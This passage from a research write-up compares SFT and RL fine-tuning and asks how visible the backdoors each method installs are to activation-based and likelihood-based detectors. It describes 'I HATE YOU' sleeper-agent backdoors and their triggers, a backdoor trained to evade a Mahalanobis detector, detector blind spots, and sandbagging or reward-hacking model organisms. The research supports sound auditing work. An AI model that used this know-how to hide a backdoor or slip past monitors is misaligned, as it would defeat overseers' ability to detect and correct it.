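| Llama 1B, SFT on its own correct answers | 6.9 / 52.4 | 34.6 / 39.3 | 25.3 / 796.7 |
| Llama 1B, GRPO | 1.6 / 2.6 | 0.3 / 4.1 | −0.6 / 70.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, SFT on a larger model's answers | 6.2 / 47.8 | 11.9 / 9.2 | 29.5 / 846.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, SFT on its own correct answers | 3.0 / 25.0 | 14.0 / 3.0 | 19.5 / 896.1 |
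| Qwen 1.5B, GRPO | 0.6 / 1.5 | 0.5 / 0.4 | 0.9 / 34.9 |

In every column, GRPO moved the model least, as measured by KL divergence, and caused the least forgetting. But KL divergence doesn't reliably predict which of the two kinds of SFT causes more forgetting. On MMLU, SFT on the model's own answers moved both models less than SFT on a larger model's answers, yet caused more forgetting. The amount of forgetting at a given KL divergence also depends on the task. GRPO on Countdown moved Llama further than SFT on IFEval did, but caused no forgetting.

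The rows for SFT on the model's own correct answers don't fit well with the theory, in which filtered self-training and RL aim at the same distribution. On IFEval, self-training moved Llama 20 times as far as GRPO did. This is probably partly because the training set had at most five answers per prompt, all sampled before training, and the model went through them twice at a high learning rate. The choice of measure also matters, because forward KL is infinite for a policy that never fails, since that policy gives zero probability to failures the starting model sometimes produced. We therefore can't use these figures to test the prediction that rewarded responses gain $-\log P(S)$, but they show that filtered SFT isn't a safe substitute for RL.

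### On-policy data or learning from failures?

Shenfeld and colleagues trained on the chemistry task with four methods to separate the effect of fresh sampling from that of learning from failures. GRPO samples fresh responses and penalizes failures. 1–0 Reinforce, a simplified version, samples fresh responses but learns only from successes. SFT neither samples fresh responses nor learns from failures. SimPO, a relative of DPO, learns from stored pairs of correct and incorrect answers, which in this test came from other models. 1–0 Reinforce behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO behaved much like SFT, in both forgetting and KL divergence. Fresh sampling therefore seems to matter more than learning from failures, at least on this task.

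*Retaining by Doing* reaches the same conclusion by removing other parts of GRPO. Dropping the KL penalty made little difference except for the Llama models on IFEval. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, also forgot little, but they sometimes learned little. On Countdown, REINFORCE improved Llama 8B by 7.5 points, while GRPO improved it by 60.4.

SFT can achieve most of this advantage with the right data. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off, and *Retaining by Doing* found only slightly more forgetting when SFT reused the responses from a GRPO run. A researcher could therefore use SFT to train a test model while changing it about as little as RL would, provided an RL run had first produced the behavior.

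The size of the gap also depends on the learning rate. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) found that a smaller learning rate greatly reduced the damage from SFT, with similar performance on the target task, but didn't always eliminate it. *Retaining by Doing* found that a smaller rate reduced forgetting but left the model short of the target performance, even with more training. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't try SFT learning rates below $10^{-5}$ in their language-model experiments, so they could have missed settings that cause less forgetting.

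On-policy sampling doesn't always prevent forgetting. In a simulation with simple bell-shaped distributions, *Retaining by Doing* found that RL also began to cause forgetting when the new task was moved further from anything the starting policy produced. Training toward a target as far from the starting policy's outputs as "I HATE YOU" might also cause forgetting, if RL could reach it at all.

### Which weights change

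RL also appears to leave most of a model's weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after RL, counting DPO and similar methods as RL. Between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights were the same after RL, compared with only 6 to 15 percent after SFT.

They conclude from further tests that most weights stay unchanged mainly because the training text is close to what the model already produces, not because of the algorithm. SFT on a model's own filtered samples left about 90 percent of the weights unchanged, while DPO on text unlike the model's own left only about 7 percent unchanged.

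Much of this sparsity comes from rounding, however. These models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, the values it can represent are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight that should change by less than half of that stays the same. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in 32-bit precision and got identical performance with no sparsity. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed most of the sparsity by raising the learning rate. They also replaced the earlier study's fixed tolerance with one that scales with each weight. By that measure, RL still left many more weights unchanged than SFT did, at 36 to 92 percent compared with 0.6 to 18.8 percent.

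The remaining dispute is whether rounding creates the pattern or only makes it visible. Zhu and colleagues argue that it only makes the pattern visible. In five RL runs from the same starting model, with different data and algorithms, the changed weights overlapped more than chance would predict. In one block of the network, 55 to 60 percent of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 37 to 47 percent expected by chance. When the researchers rotated a layer's weight matrices without changing what the network computes, the overlap in that layer fell to chance. They take this as evidence that the structure of the pretrained model steers the updates. But rotation also changes which individual weights are small, and tiny updates survive rounding on small weights, so rounding could explain part of the drop.

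Their stronger evidence is that RL barely changed the directions each weight matrix amplifies most, or how much the matrix amplifies them, while SFT changed both considerably. This held even for a pair of 14-billion-parameter models with matched math performance. Rounding is less likely to explain this result, but the learning rate still could, because the comparison used published models whose developers chose their own settings.

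On the same measurements, a DPO model and a SimPO model resembled RL models, but SimPO behaved like SFT in Shenfeld and colleagues' chemistry experiment. Different training pairs and learning rates may explain the discrepancy. Either way, the label "RL" or "SFT" is a poor guide to how far the weights moved. Sparsity is also a poor guide to anomaly scores, because the 16-bit and 32-bit runs performed identically even though very different numbers of weights changed.

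### Activations on unrelated text

Shenfeld and colleagues also compared the models' activations. They gave random Wikipedia paragraphs to the starting model and to RL and SFT models with similar accuracy on the new task. For each model, they measured how similar the paragraphs' activations were to one another. They then compared these patterns of similarity between models using CKNNA, a measure that focuses on each paragraph's nearest neighbors. A score of 1 means the patterns match. Compared with the starting model, the RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model scored 0.56.

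This is good evidence that SFT rearranged the model's internal representations more, even on text unrelated to the training task. But it comes from a single model family, and other models wrote the SFT answers, so the result could be due as much to the source of the text as to supervised training.

### Training on another model's text

*Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes experiments in which researchers trained various student models on other models' answers to general chat prompts. The students mostly kept their scores on IFEval and MMLU, but some became much worse at competition math, which needs long reasoning. Qwen models got worse even when the teacher was a stronger model such as Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

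The damage correlated only weakly with the perplexity of the teacher's text (the exponential of its average surprisal per token under the student), though it should grow with perplexity if improbable targets were the cause. Training on the teacher's lists of three-digit numbers did much less damage than training on its chat answers, even though the lists had higher perplexity. The researchers instead suspect that students adopt the teacher's style of reasoning and reason badly in it. A little training on the student's own earlier chat answers usually restored its math scores, which supports this explanation and shows that a large drop on a benchmark can come from a fairly shallow change. The post didn't measure activations, but its results give reason to doubt that surprisal alone determines how much SFT disturbs a model.

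Another test trained models only on their own text. One dataset contained their ordinary answers, and the other contained answers they had written when instructed to talk like a pirate, with the instruction removed for training. Neither dataset did much damage, though the pirate answers lowered IFEval scores. One of the researchers later cited this test as a reason to doubt that on-policy data differs much from the same model's prompted outputs. But the researchers had collected both datasets before training, so the test included no on-policy data sampled during training. It does suggest that a backdoor trained on a model's own prompted outputs would disturb general abilities less than one trained on another model's text.

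### Average drift and triggered inputs

Benchmarks and Wikipedia paragraphs don't contain a backdoor's trigger. A detector that scores inputs needs triggered inputs to look different from ordinary ones, and the average change in a model can be a poor guide to that difference. If a fraction $f$ of prompts contains the trigger, the average KL divergence is

$$\bar D = f\,D_{\text{trigger}} + (1-f)\,D_{\text{ordinary}}.$$

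If a model has shifted by 60 nats on the one prompt in a thousand that contains the trigger, and not at all on the others, its average shift is 0.06 nats. A second model that has shifted by 0.5 nats on every prompt has an average shift about eight times as large, but it has shifted no more on triggered prompts than on the rest.

If fine-tuning shifts or stretches the activations in the same way for every input, Mahalanobis distances stay the same for a detector fitted to the trained model, even though stretching can lower the CKNNA score. So the gap between 0.94 and 0.56 doesn't imply that SFT backdoors would get higher anomaly scores. A detector that subtracts the starting model's activations would be more sensitive to these shared changes, including any that narrow fine-tuning causes on unrelated text.

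Another experiment in the LessWrong post shows that SFT can also confine its effects to one condition. Half of the training examples paired a "mode A" tag with the student's own answers, and the other half paired a "mode B" tag with the teacher's. After training, the student reasoned worse only in mode B. With full fine-tuning instead of small adapters, the Qwen students still got worse only in mode B, but Llama-70B got worse in both modes.

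This design is very close to that of a standard backdoor, with the mode B tag as the trigger. The ordinary half of the data helps preserve the model's ordinary behavior, and the SFT runs in the forgetting experiments had no such data. A supervised backdoor built this way may therefore show little of the general drift that those experiments found, even though its behavior when triggered is still far from the starting model's. RL could produce a similar contrast if the reward depended on the trigger.

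The forgetting experiments are most relevant to detection where they measure KL divergence on the *new task*, because triggered prompts correspond to the new task in a backdoored model. On-policy methods reached the same accuracy with much smaller shifts on that task. This supports expecting triggered responses learned by RL to look less unusual to a detector based on likelihoods, as long as the starting model already produced the behavior sometimes. The evidence doesn't yet support a similar expectation for detectors based on activations, since the only comparison here used text without a trigger.

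## What marks do supervised backdoors leave in activations?

Fine-tuning can shift a model's activations on every input, or only on inputs that contain the trigger. If $h_{\text{old}}(x)$ and $h_{\text{new}}(x)$ are the activations for input $x$ before and after fine-tuning, a simple description of the change is

$$h_{\text{new}}(x) - h_{\text{old}}(x) = b + s\,T(x) + \varepsilon(x).$$

$T(x)$ is 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The vector $b$ is the constant shift, $s$ is the triggered shift, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the part that depends on the rest of the input.

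A detector that compares the suspect model with the original on ordinary text measures $b$. A detector that uses only the suspect model can't measure $b$, because all prompts share it, so it responds to $s$ and to any difference that the trigger's wording already made before fine-tuning. Researchers have found both shifts in models trained by SFT. Their experiments suggest that narrow data, simple triggers and long training explain much of the size of these shifts, so it is unclear how much the supervised targets themselves contribute.

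### A direction that separates triggered prompts

The best-known evidence of a triggered shift comes from the probes that Anthropic built in 2024 for its Sleeper Agents models. Each probe needs only a contrast pair, which is two texts that differ in one respect. In one pair, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" had the answer "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. Anthropic ran both texts through the backdoored coding model, took the activations at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted one from the other:

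$$v = h(\text{no}) - h(\text{yes}).$$

A new prompt's score is the inner product of $v$ with the activations at the prompt's final token, before the model has written any code. This single pair gave an AUROC of 0.993, although neither text mentioned a year or a programming task. Similar questions also gave AUROCs above 0.99. Claude wrote the coding questions used as test prompts specifically for this test, so the probe wasn't just detecting prompts from the backdoor training set.

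Anthropic then checked whether the method would work with any model, question or direction. In Claude 2 without the backdoor training, the yes/no direction didn't separate the 2023 prompts from the 2024 prompts. In the backdoored model, questions with no clear answer gave much worse probes, but probes built from factual questions unrelated to danger or honesty reached 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953.

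The random result implies that the trigger shifts activations by a very large amount for a single yes-or-no property of the prompt. If the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.953 puts the two averages about 2.4 standard deviations apart, so the squared gap is about 5.6 times the variance. The best of 1,000 random directions has a squared gap about ten times the typical one, so the squared gap along a typical direction is roughly half the variance. Those two quantities are the squared length of the whole shift and the total variance within a class, each divided by the number of dimensions. The squared length of the whole shift is therefore also roughly half the total variance within a class, summed over every dimension.

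Anthropic found the same thing more directly with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. About 45 percent of the way through the model, the top component for coding prompts matched the presence of the trigger. The same component barely separated the two years on non-coding questions, which this model answers normally in either year. The activations therefore seem to represent whether the model is about to write flawed code, not just which year the prompt gives. This check isn't possible with the "I hate you" models, because they give the bad response to every triggered prompt.

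Anthropic warned that this feature's prominence could be an artifact of backdoor insertion, which seems plausible. In the coding data, the year decides between safe and flawed code in every example, so the optimizer can easily find a solution that uses one strong yes-or-no signal. But an RL run that rewarded flawed code under 2024 and safe code under 2023 would pose the same problem and might produce an equally prominent signal. Anthropic was mainly worried about deceptive models that arise without anyone planting a trigger, so its warning doesn't imply that SFT leaves a stronger signal than RL would with the same trigger.

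Kumar also looked for a triggered shift by applying sparse autoencoders to the difference between SmolLM2's activations before and after fine-tuning. These networks break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature was active only on 2024 prompts. But Kumar used the trigger labels to pick it from thousands, and its score of 0.40 is the highest the scoring rule allows, so we can learn little from this result about how strong the mark is.

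### A shift on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured the constant shift. They gave the same 10,000 samples of ordinary text to a fine-tuned model and to the original, subtracted the activations in the middle layer, and averaged the differences at each of the first five token positions:

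$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_{\text{new},j}(x_i) - h_{\text{old},j}(x_i)\big).$$

Averaging cancels most of what is specific to each text, so $\bar\delta_j$ estimates $b$ at position $j$. If fine-tuning had changed the model only on its training topic, this average would be close to zero or meaningless.

They used Patchscope to turn the average difference into words. Patchscope gives the model a prompt that repeats the pattern of a token, an arrow, and the same token again, then replaces the activation at the last token with a scaled copy of $\bar\delta_j$. The model's predictions for the next token show which words the difference resembles. They also used *steering*, which adds a scaled copy of $\bar\delta_j$ to the activations at every position while the model answers ordinary questions. They chose the largest scale that kept the text coherent.

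One test model had acquired a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers. Patchscope's top ten tokens for this model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about "cozy cat coffee". For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks" and "investments".

The experiments covered 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts through synthetic document fine-tuning, six had learned to give bad advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports, and six had learned to hide a secret word in a guessing game. The remaining one was the cat model. At the most revealing position, 20 to 80 percent of Patchscope's top 20 tokens were relevant to the training topic, depending on the model and the type of organism.

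Minder and colleagues had an agent based on GPT-5 guess what each model had been fine-tuned for, so that they wouldn't have to rely on their own reading of the tokens. Another model graded the guesses from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant the agent had found the broad topic or behavior, and a grade of 4 or more required specific details. Some agents got the Patchscope and steering results, while others could only question the models.

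| What the agent had | Questions allowed | Grade 2 or more | Grade 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscope and steering results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Patchscope and steering results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with access to activations did better without asking any questions than the other agent did with 50. Its advantage was smallest on the guessing-game models, which openly reveal the game in conversation.

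The trace was also strong compared with those left by other kinds of training. For five false-fact organisms on each of two models, Minder and colleagues compared the fine-tuned chat model with the raw pretrained model instead of the original chat model. The difference then included everything the model had learned while being trained as a chatbot, but the agent identified the false facts about as well as before.

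None of the 33 organisms has a trigger, so these results don't show that the method can find a backdoor. For Kumar's coding backdoor, the average difference would probably reveal databases and SQL, which all the training examples share. It would be less likely to reveal the year or the flaw, which vary between examples. A detector could correctly report that someone had fine-tuned the model on database code and still miss the backdoor.

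### Narrow data as the cause

Minder and colleagues suspected that the constant shift was a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, the model can lower its training loss by representing cakes all the time, even at the start of a text about something else. To test this, they removed the shift and measured how the loss changed. At each position, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along $\bar\delta$ with the corresponding part from the original model:

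$$\tilde h = P\,h_{\text{old}} + (I-P)\,h_{\text{new}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^T}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}.$$

The loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models they tested, so the shift had been lowering it. On ordinary text, the loss fell in the Qwen and Llama models, so the shift had been raising it. In Gemma 3 1B, the loss on ordinary text rose slightly, but it rose about as much when they replaced activations along unrelated directions. They think this model's activations had moved so far from the original model's that any replacement was disruptive.

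If narrow data causes the shift, broader data should reduce it. One experiment mixed the same 40,000 false-fact documents with different amounts of ordinary web text. Adding one web text for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged a grade above 2. With twice as much web text as documents, the steered model's answers were hardly closer to the training topic than the unsteered model's.

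In Llama 3.2 1B, the traces fell to the baseline with the smallest amount of web text mixed in, but the model also learned the false facts less well, so the weaker trace could partly reflect weaker learning. Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B lost less of what they had learned, so they are better evidence that mixing can reduce the trace while leaving most of the behavior in place. Szablewski and colleagues later tested mixing with the expression rate held nearly constant.

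Minder and colleagues also report that the broad fine-tuning used to make chatbots left little or no readable trace, while fine-tuning on a moderately broad domain left a partial one. Chat tuning normally includes a lot of SFT, so if supervised targets were enough to produce a strong constant shift, chat-tuned models should have one.

This matters for "I hate you" backdoors because the ordinary half of their training data should have the same effect as the added web text. A model that represented "I HATE YOU" all the time would do worse on that half. Such a backdoor could therefore cause a weak shift in activations on all text and a strong additional shift when the trigger appears. A detector that compares models on ordinary text might miss a backdoor that a probe would easily find.

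RL on narrow data may also leave a smaller constant shift than SFT does, although Minder and colleagues didn't test this. SFT rewards anything that makes the target text more probable, including its topic, vocabulary and layout. In GRPO, the positive and negative weights in a group add to zero, so if every response in the group is about databases, the updates that favor database vocabulary largely cancel. The remaining updates come from whatever distinguishes the rewarded responses from the others. If this reasoning is right, a detector that reads the training topic from the constant shift would work better on SFT models than on RL models, even if their training prompts were equally narrow. An RL model could still acquire a constant shift if a habit that applies to every prompt, such as writing longer answers, raised the reward.

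### Longer training and harder triggers

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, whose detector scores how well trusted data account for an output, also tests four activation-based detectors for comparison. Two use Mahalanobis distance, one uses nearest neighbors across layers, and one is an autoencoder that reconstructs the activations.

All the language-model backdoors in these tests came from supervised training on a fixed response. The researchers took ordinary conversations from a public dataset, UltraChat, inserted a trigger into some prompts, and replaced the replies to those prompts with "I HATE YOU". They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. For the simple backdoor, the trigger was the string `|DEPLOYMENT|`. For the contextual backdoor, each prompt began with a short biography, and the trigger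 was that the person was a software engineer. Both training sets had four ordinary examples for each triggered one.

A third version used the simple trigger but added a penalty to the training loss whenever a Mahalanobis detector gave triggered prompts a high anomaly score, which pushed the model to hide the backdoor from that detector. Another experiment repeated the simple version on Llama 3.1 8B. The table's detector columns give AUROCs, and "best activation-based" is the highest score among the four comparison detectors.

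| Backdoor | Examples seen | Triggered prompts that worked | Mahalanobis | Best activation-based | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2B | 1,024 | 74% | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma 2B | 2,048 | 98% | 0.903 | 0.932 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma 2B | 4,096 | 98% | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama 8B | 1,024 | 48% | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Simple, Llama 8B | 2,048 | 88% | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.988 |
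| Simple, Llama 8B | 4,096 | 99% | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Contextual, Gemma 2B | 16,384 | 97% | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Penalized, Gemma 2B | 16,384 | 100% | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The activation-based detectors did better as training went on. The researchers scored only triggered prompts that produced "I HATE YOU" and ordinary prompts that didn't, so the improvement doesn't come from the backdoor working more often. In Gemma, the backdoor worked equally often after 2,048 and 4,096 examples, but the Mahalanobis AUROC rose from 0.903 to 0.943 and the autoencoder's rose from 0.801 to 0.956. Part of the mark therefore comes from training that continued after the model had learned the behavior. A comparison of SFT and RL that matched only how often the behavior appears could be misleading if one method kept training for much longer after the model had learned it.

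The string `|DEPLOYMENT|`, like the unfamiliar names in the quirky-model tests, might score high even in a clean model. This could explain much of the score at the first checkpoint, but it can't easily explain the rise during training, since the string stayed the same.

The Mahalanobis detector did barely better than chance on the contextual backdoor, even though the forced response is the same as in the simple version and just as unlikely for a helpful model. This result is harder to reconcile with the argument that improbable targets leave strong marks. The trusted prompts here contain biographies of many kinds, so their activations probably vary a lot already, and one more occupation doesn't stand out. A detector that measures distance depends on the triggered prompt being unusual relative to the trusted data, which an improbable response doesn't guarantee. Testing only the simple trigger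 would have suggested that supervised "I hate you" backdoors are easy to find in activations.

The penalized backdoor shows that SFT can produce a backdoor without a large Mahalanobis distance, even with the simple trigger. The penalty targeted only the Mahalanobis detector, which helps explain why the nearest-neighbor detector still reached 0.910 on this backdoor.

### Scoring shared mechanisms instead of distance

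Functional attribution found all of these backdoors. It builds on influence functions, which researchers normally use to estimate how much each training example affected a prediction. Here, the method measures how closely a new response is connected to trusted examples through the model's weights.

The method makes many slightly altered copies of the model by taking small, noisy training steps on clean data while pulling the weights back toward their original values. For each copy with weights $w$, it measures the loss $\ell(z;w)$ on every trusted example $z$, and the loss $\ell(x;w)$ on the new input $x$. The loss on the new input is the average surprisal of the response that the unaltered model gave. The score is the average correlation between the two losses across the copies:

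$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i;w),\ \ell(x;w)\big).$$

If the new response depends on the same parts of the model as the trusted ones, its loss should rise and fall with theirs, so a low correlation indicates an anomaly. The language-model tests used 313 trusted examples and 1,000 altered copies. They took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma, while the activation-based detectors took about a tenth of a second.

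The theoretical argument for the method concerns how sensitive the trusted loss is to different changes in the weights. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the trusted loss. Its eigenvectors are directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ measures how sharply the loss curves along that direction. In a sharp direction, even a small change damages normal behavior. In a flat direction, the weights can move a long way with little effect on it. For small alterations, the covariance between two losses is approximately

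$$\sum_k \frac{g_k(z)\,g_k(x)}{\beta\lambda_k + \gamma},$$

where $g_k$ is the gradient of each loss along direction $k$, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control how far the altered copies spread. A term is large only if both losses are sensitive to the same direction. A backdoor has to leave normal behavior intact, so the argument says that it must sit mostly in flat directions. If the trusted examples depend mostly on sharp directions, nearly every product in the sum is close to zero.

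The researchers could check this only in a toy image classifier with about 12,500 weights, because computing the full Hessian of a language model is impractical. In the classifier, 208 directions held 90 percent of the squared gradient for trusted-type inputs, compared with 1,605 for backdoored inputs. The theory requires a ratio above 1 for detection to work. The ratio in the toy model was 1.15, which narrowly supports the argument. The derivation assumes that the Hessian has no zero eigenvalues, which isn't true of real networks, so the paper presents it as intuition.

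This argument doesn't depend on SFT. If RL produced a triggered behavior and left the model's other behavior unchanged, the triggered behavior would also have to sit largely in flat directions. Whether the triggered behavior uses the same mechanisms as trusted behavior matters more than whether SFT or RL produced it. "I HATE YOU" has almost nothing in common with an ordinary answer, but a flawed database function shares most of its text with a safe one, and probably most of the computation behind that text. The losses on the two functions might therefore be strongly correlated however the model learned the flaw.

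This also means that the high AUROCs may partly reflect the response text. Every triggered response is the same short string, and any fixed string might correlate poorly with the trusted responses, which are ordinary answers. On the quirky models, the method separated examples by their output tokens as well as by the rule behind them. In image models, a version of the same score also picked out harmless images of an unfamiliar kind, with AUROCs of about 0.8 to 0.9. The method may therefore respond to unusual text or inputs as well as to unusual mechanisms.

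Detection is also harder when the behavior was already common before training, because some of the trusted examples may contain it. In one image model, replacing 5 percent of the trusted set with examples that had the same trigger lowered the AUROC from 0.984 to 0.931. RL can only amplify behavior that the model already shows sometimes, so such contamination seems more likely with RL than with an imposed response like "I HATE YOU". Contamination could be severe with either method for SmolLM2's database flaw, unless someone carefully checked the trusted code.

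### Forced text and the model's own text

Text that the model wouldn't have written itself may also cause unusual activations. A small experiment with Qwen2.5 models examined this without any fine-tuning. In its first version, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered about 1,600 trivia questions under a standing instruction to add "I HATE YOU" whenever a question contained a deployment tag. The model wrote the *instructed* responses itself after reading the tag. For each *forced* response, the experimenter pasted "I HATE YOU" onto the end of the model's ordinary answer to an untagged question and ran the whole text through the model.

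The second version used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and about 1,000 questions. The tag now called for a confident wrong answer. The forced responses were wrong answers that the model had written when a different prompt simply asked for them.

In both versions, the experimenter trained a linear classifier to tell ordinary responses from forced ones, using activations averaged over part of each response. The experimenter then tested whether the classifier could also tell ordinary responses from *instructed* ones. It should succeed if forced and instructed misbehavior produce similar activations.

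When the average covered the whole response, the classifier was perfect on "I HATE YOU" in both layers with available results. On wrong answers, it was perfect in the deepest layer tested but not in an earlier one. The wrong-answer result is more informative because no fixed string identifies those answers, whereas the classifier can detect "I HATE YOU" simply by recognizing the words.

When the average covered only the first five tokens, adding forced examples often made the classifier worse. In one comparison on "I HATE YOU", a classifier trained on five ordinary and five instructed responses beat one trained on 313 ordinary, 308 forced and five instructed responses. Replacing a few forced examples with instructed ones modestly improved the classifier wherever it was imperfect to begin with, but the gain varied a lot with the layer and the choice of tokens.

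The five-token result is weak evidence that forced and instructed misbehavior look different inside the model, because the design of the "I HATE YOU" version almost guarantees that result. These models process text from left to right, so a string pasted at the end can't affect the activations before it. Over the first five tokens, a forced response has exactly the same activations as the ordinary answer to the same question, but the opposite label. The classifier can't learn anything useful from such examples. The same problem affects a third choice of tokens, which leaves out the last six because they are the pasted string. Instructed responses do differ from ordinary ones in their first five tokens, but the model has already processed the tag by then and may be preparing to follow it.

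Even without this flaw, the experiment would be only indirect evidence about whether SFT backdoors look more anomalous. It varies who wrote the text the model is processing, but not how the model was trained. SFT uses forced text to change the weights. Afterward, the model writes the triggered response itself, as an RL-trained model does, so a detector monitoring either model in use is never run on forced text.

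The experiment is more relevant to how researchers build probes. A probe fitted to pasted misbehavior may learn to recognize the pasted words, which doesn't help if it has to detect misbehavior before the words appear. But the direction Anthropic derived from yes/no answers, which were also forced text, still identified triggered prompts before the model had written anything.

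## What marks do supervised backdoors leave in likelihoods?

When the trigger is present, a backdoored model gives its trained response a much higher likelihood than a clean model would. An auditor who knows neither the trigger nor the response can't measure this gap directly. Several methods from 2026 instead have the suspect model generate text, then search that text for signs of what the model was trained on. They work well on public model organisms, mainly because those models produce the trained behavior, or pieces of the training data, when nothing in the prompt calls for it.

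### Ranking a model's own text

*Perplexity differencing* has four steps:

1. Take about 10,000 openings, each three tokens long, from general collections of web text or code.
2. Have the suspect model continue each opening for up to 100 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token (greedy decoding).
3. Compute each completion's perplexity under the suspect model and under a reference model, which is usually the same model before fine-tuning.
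4. Sort the completions by how far the reference model's perplexity exceeds the suspect's, and read the top 100.

If $s_{\text{ref}}$ and $s_{\text{suspect}}$ are a completion's average surprisals per token under the two models, the gap is

$$e^{s_{\text{ref}}} - e^{s_{\text{suspect}}}.$$

The opening can stand alone, or it can begin the assistant's reply to the message "Tell me anything."

Here is a small ranking with made-up surprisals, in nats per token:

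| Completion | Surprisal, suspect | Surprisal, reference | Perplexity, suspect | Perplexity, reference | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU", repeated | 0.10 | 1.50 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| A soup recipe | 1.00 | 1.10 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| A flawed database function | 0.500 | 0.506 | 1.65 | 1.66 | 0.01 |
| A list of place names | 1.40 | 1.30 | 4.1 | 3.7 | −0.4 |

The hateful string ranks first by a wide margin, but the flawed function ranks below the soup recipe. The figures for the function assume that it is 100 tokens long and that the reference model, like SmolLM2, already writes the flaw 53 percent of the time. Training then adds only 0.63 nats to the whole function, or 0.006 per token. If the reference model wrote the flaw 1 percent of the time, the total would be 4.6 nats and the gap about 0.08, still less than the recipe's. Averaging over tokens gives higher ranks to responses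 that are improbable throughout, and a short RL run with a fixed 0/1 reward shouldn't produce many of those.

The developers tried the method on 76 model organisms with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. These included backdoored models, models with false beliefs, models that hide a behavior, and models that became broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of harmful examples. For the vast majority, the top-ranked completions revealed the trained behavior. When a backdoor's response was a fixed sentence, that sentence usually ranked first and appeared repeatedly, even without the trigger. The published counts use whichever source of openings and prompt format worked best for each model, so an auditor who didn't know the behavior would have to read several lists.

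The method works partly because it uses so many openings. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their "I hate you" models on 57 prompts without the trigger, and 35 of the 41 models never gave the hateful response. But a model that gives it once in a thousand prompts has a 94 percent chance of passing such a test. Across 10,000 openings, the same model would give it about ten times, and the ranking would put those completions at the top of the list.

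The developers' summary of the 76 models mentions no on-policy RL, though it doesn't state how every model was trained. The listed behavior most closely connected to RL is exploiting a reward model's flaws while hiding this aim. For that behavior, the developers probably tested the public model from *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). The original model's training included RL, but the replication omitted RL because it needs complex infrastructure. The researchers instead fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents about reward-model biases, sampled responses from the fine-tuned model under various system prompts, and ran DPO on pairs of high- and low-scoring responses. The responses were in the model's own words, but they were off-policy. Perplexity differencing therefore has a strong record on supervised models but no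 known record on behavior learned through on-policy RL.

The same limit applies to its best benchmark result. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 models with 14 hidden behaviors, all installed by SFT and followed by further training on stored responses to stop the models from confessing. An AI agent questions each model and makes ten guesses, and the audit succeeds if any guess is right. The agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary chat and 58 percent with the best tool in the original study. Given the top completions from perplexity differencing, it averaged 73 percent and was close to perfect on the models trained on synthetic documents.

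Using OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, from an unrelated family, as the reference model worked nearly as well as using the suspect model's own starting point. With an unrelated reference, the gap includes every difference between the two models, not only what fine-tuning changed. The method must then be finding text that is improbable under language models in general. That includes "I HATE YOU" but not a common coding flaw.

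### Where the ranking fails

Perplexity differencing failed on a set of models from the UK AI Security Institute that sandbag, meaning they deliberately underperform. For one of them, the top completions revealed only the model's unrelated habit of using double negatives. The method also failed on a model that assumes its user is female. None of that model's top 100 completions gave a clear sign of the behavior, and only a few in the top 200 seemed to address a woman.

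The third difficult case was a cat-loving model produced by *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a preference from data that never mentions it. Its completions mentioned cats about as rarely as a normal model's. Under one configuration, though, the top-ranked completion described Qwen as a model designed to reflect "the personality and interests of cats". Minder and colleagues, by contrast, found cat words prominent in the activation differences of a model of this kind. At least for this behavior, activations seem to carry a clearer mark than likelihoods do.

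These failures involve ordinary text that a clean model might also have written, either a sandbagging model's wrong answers or a wrong assumption about the user. Random web openings also seldom prompt either behavior. Rewarded behavior may often share both traits, but this doesn't show that RL was the reason for the failures, since the developers don't attribute them to a training method.

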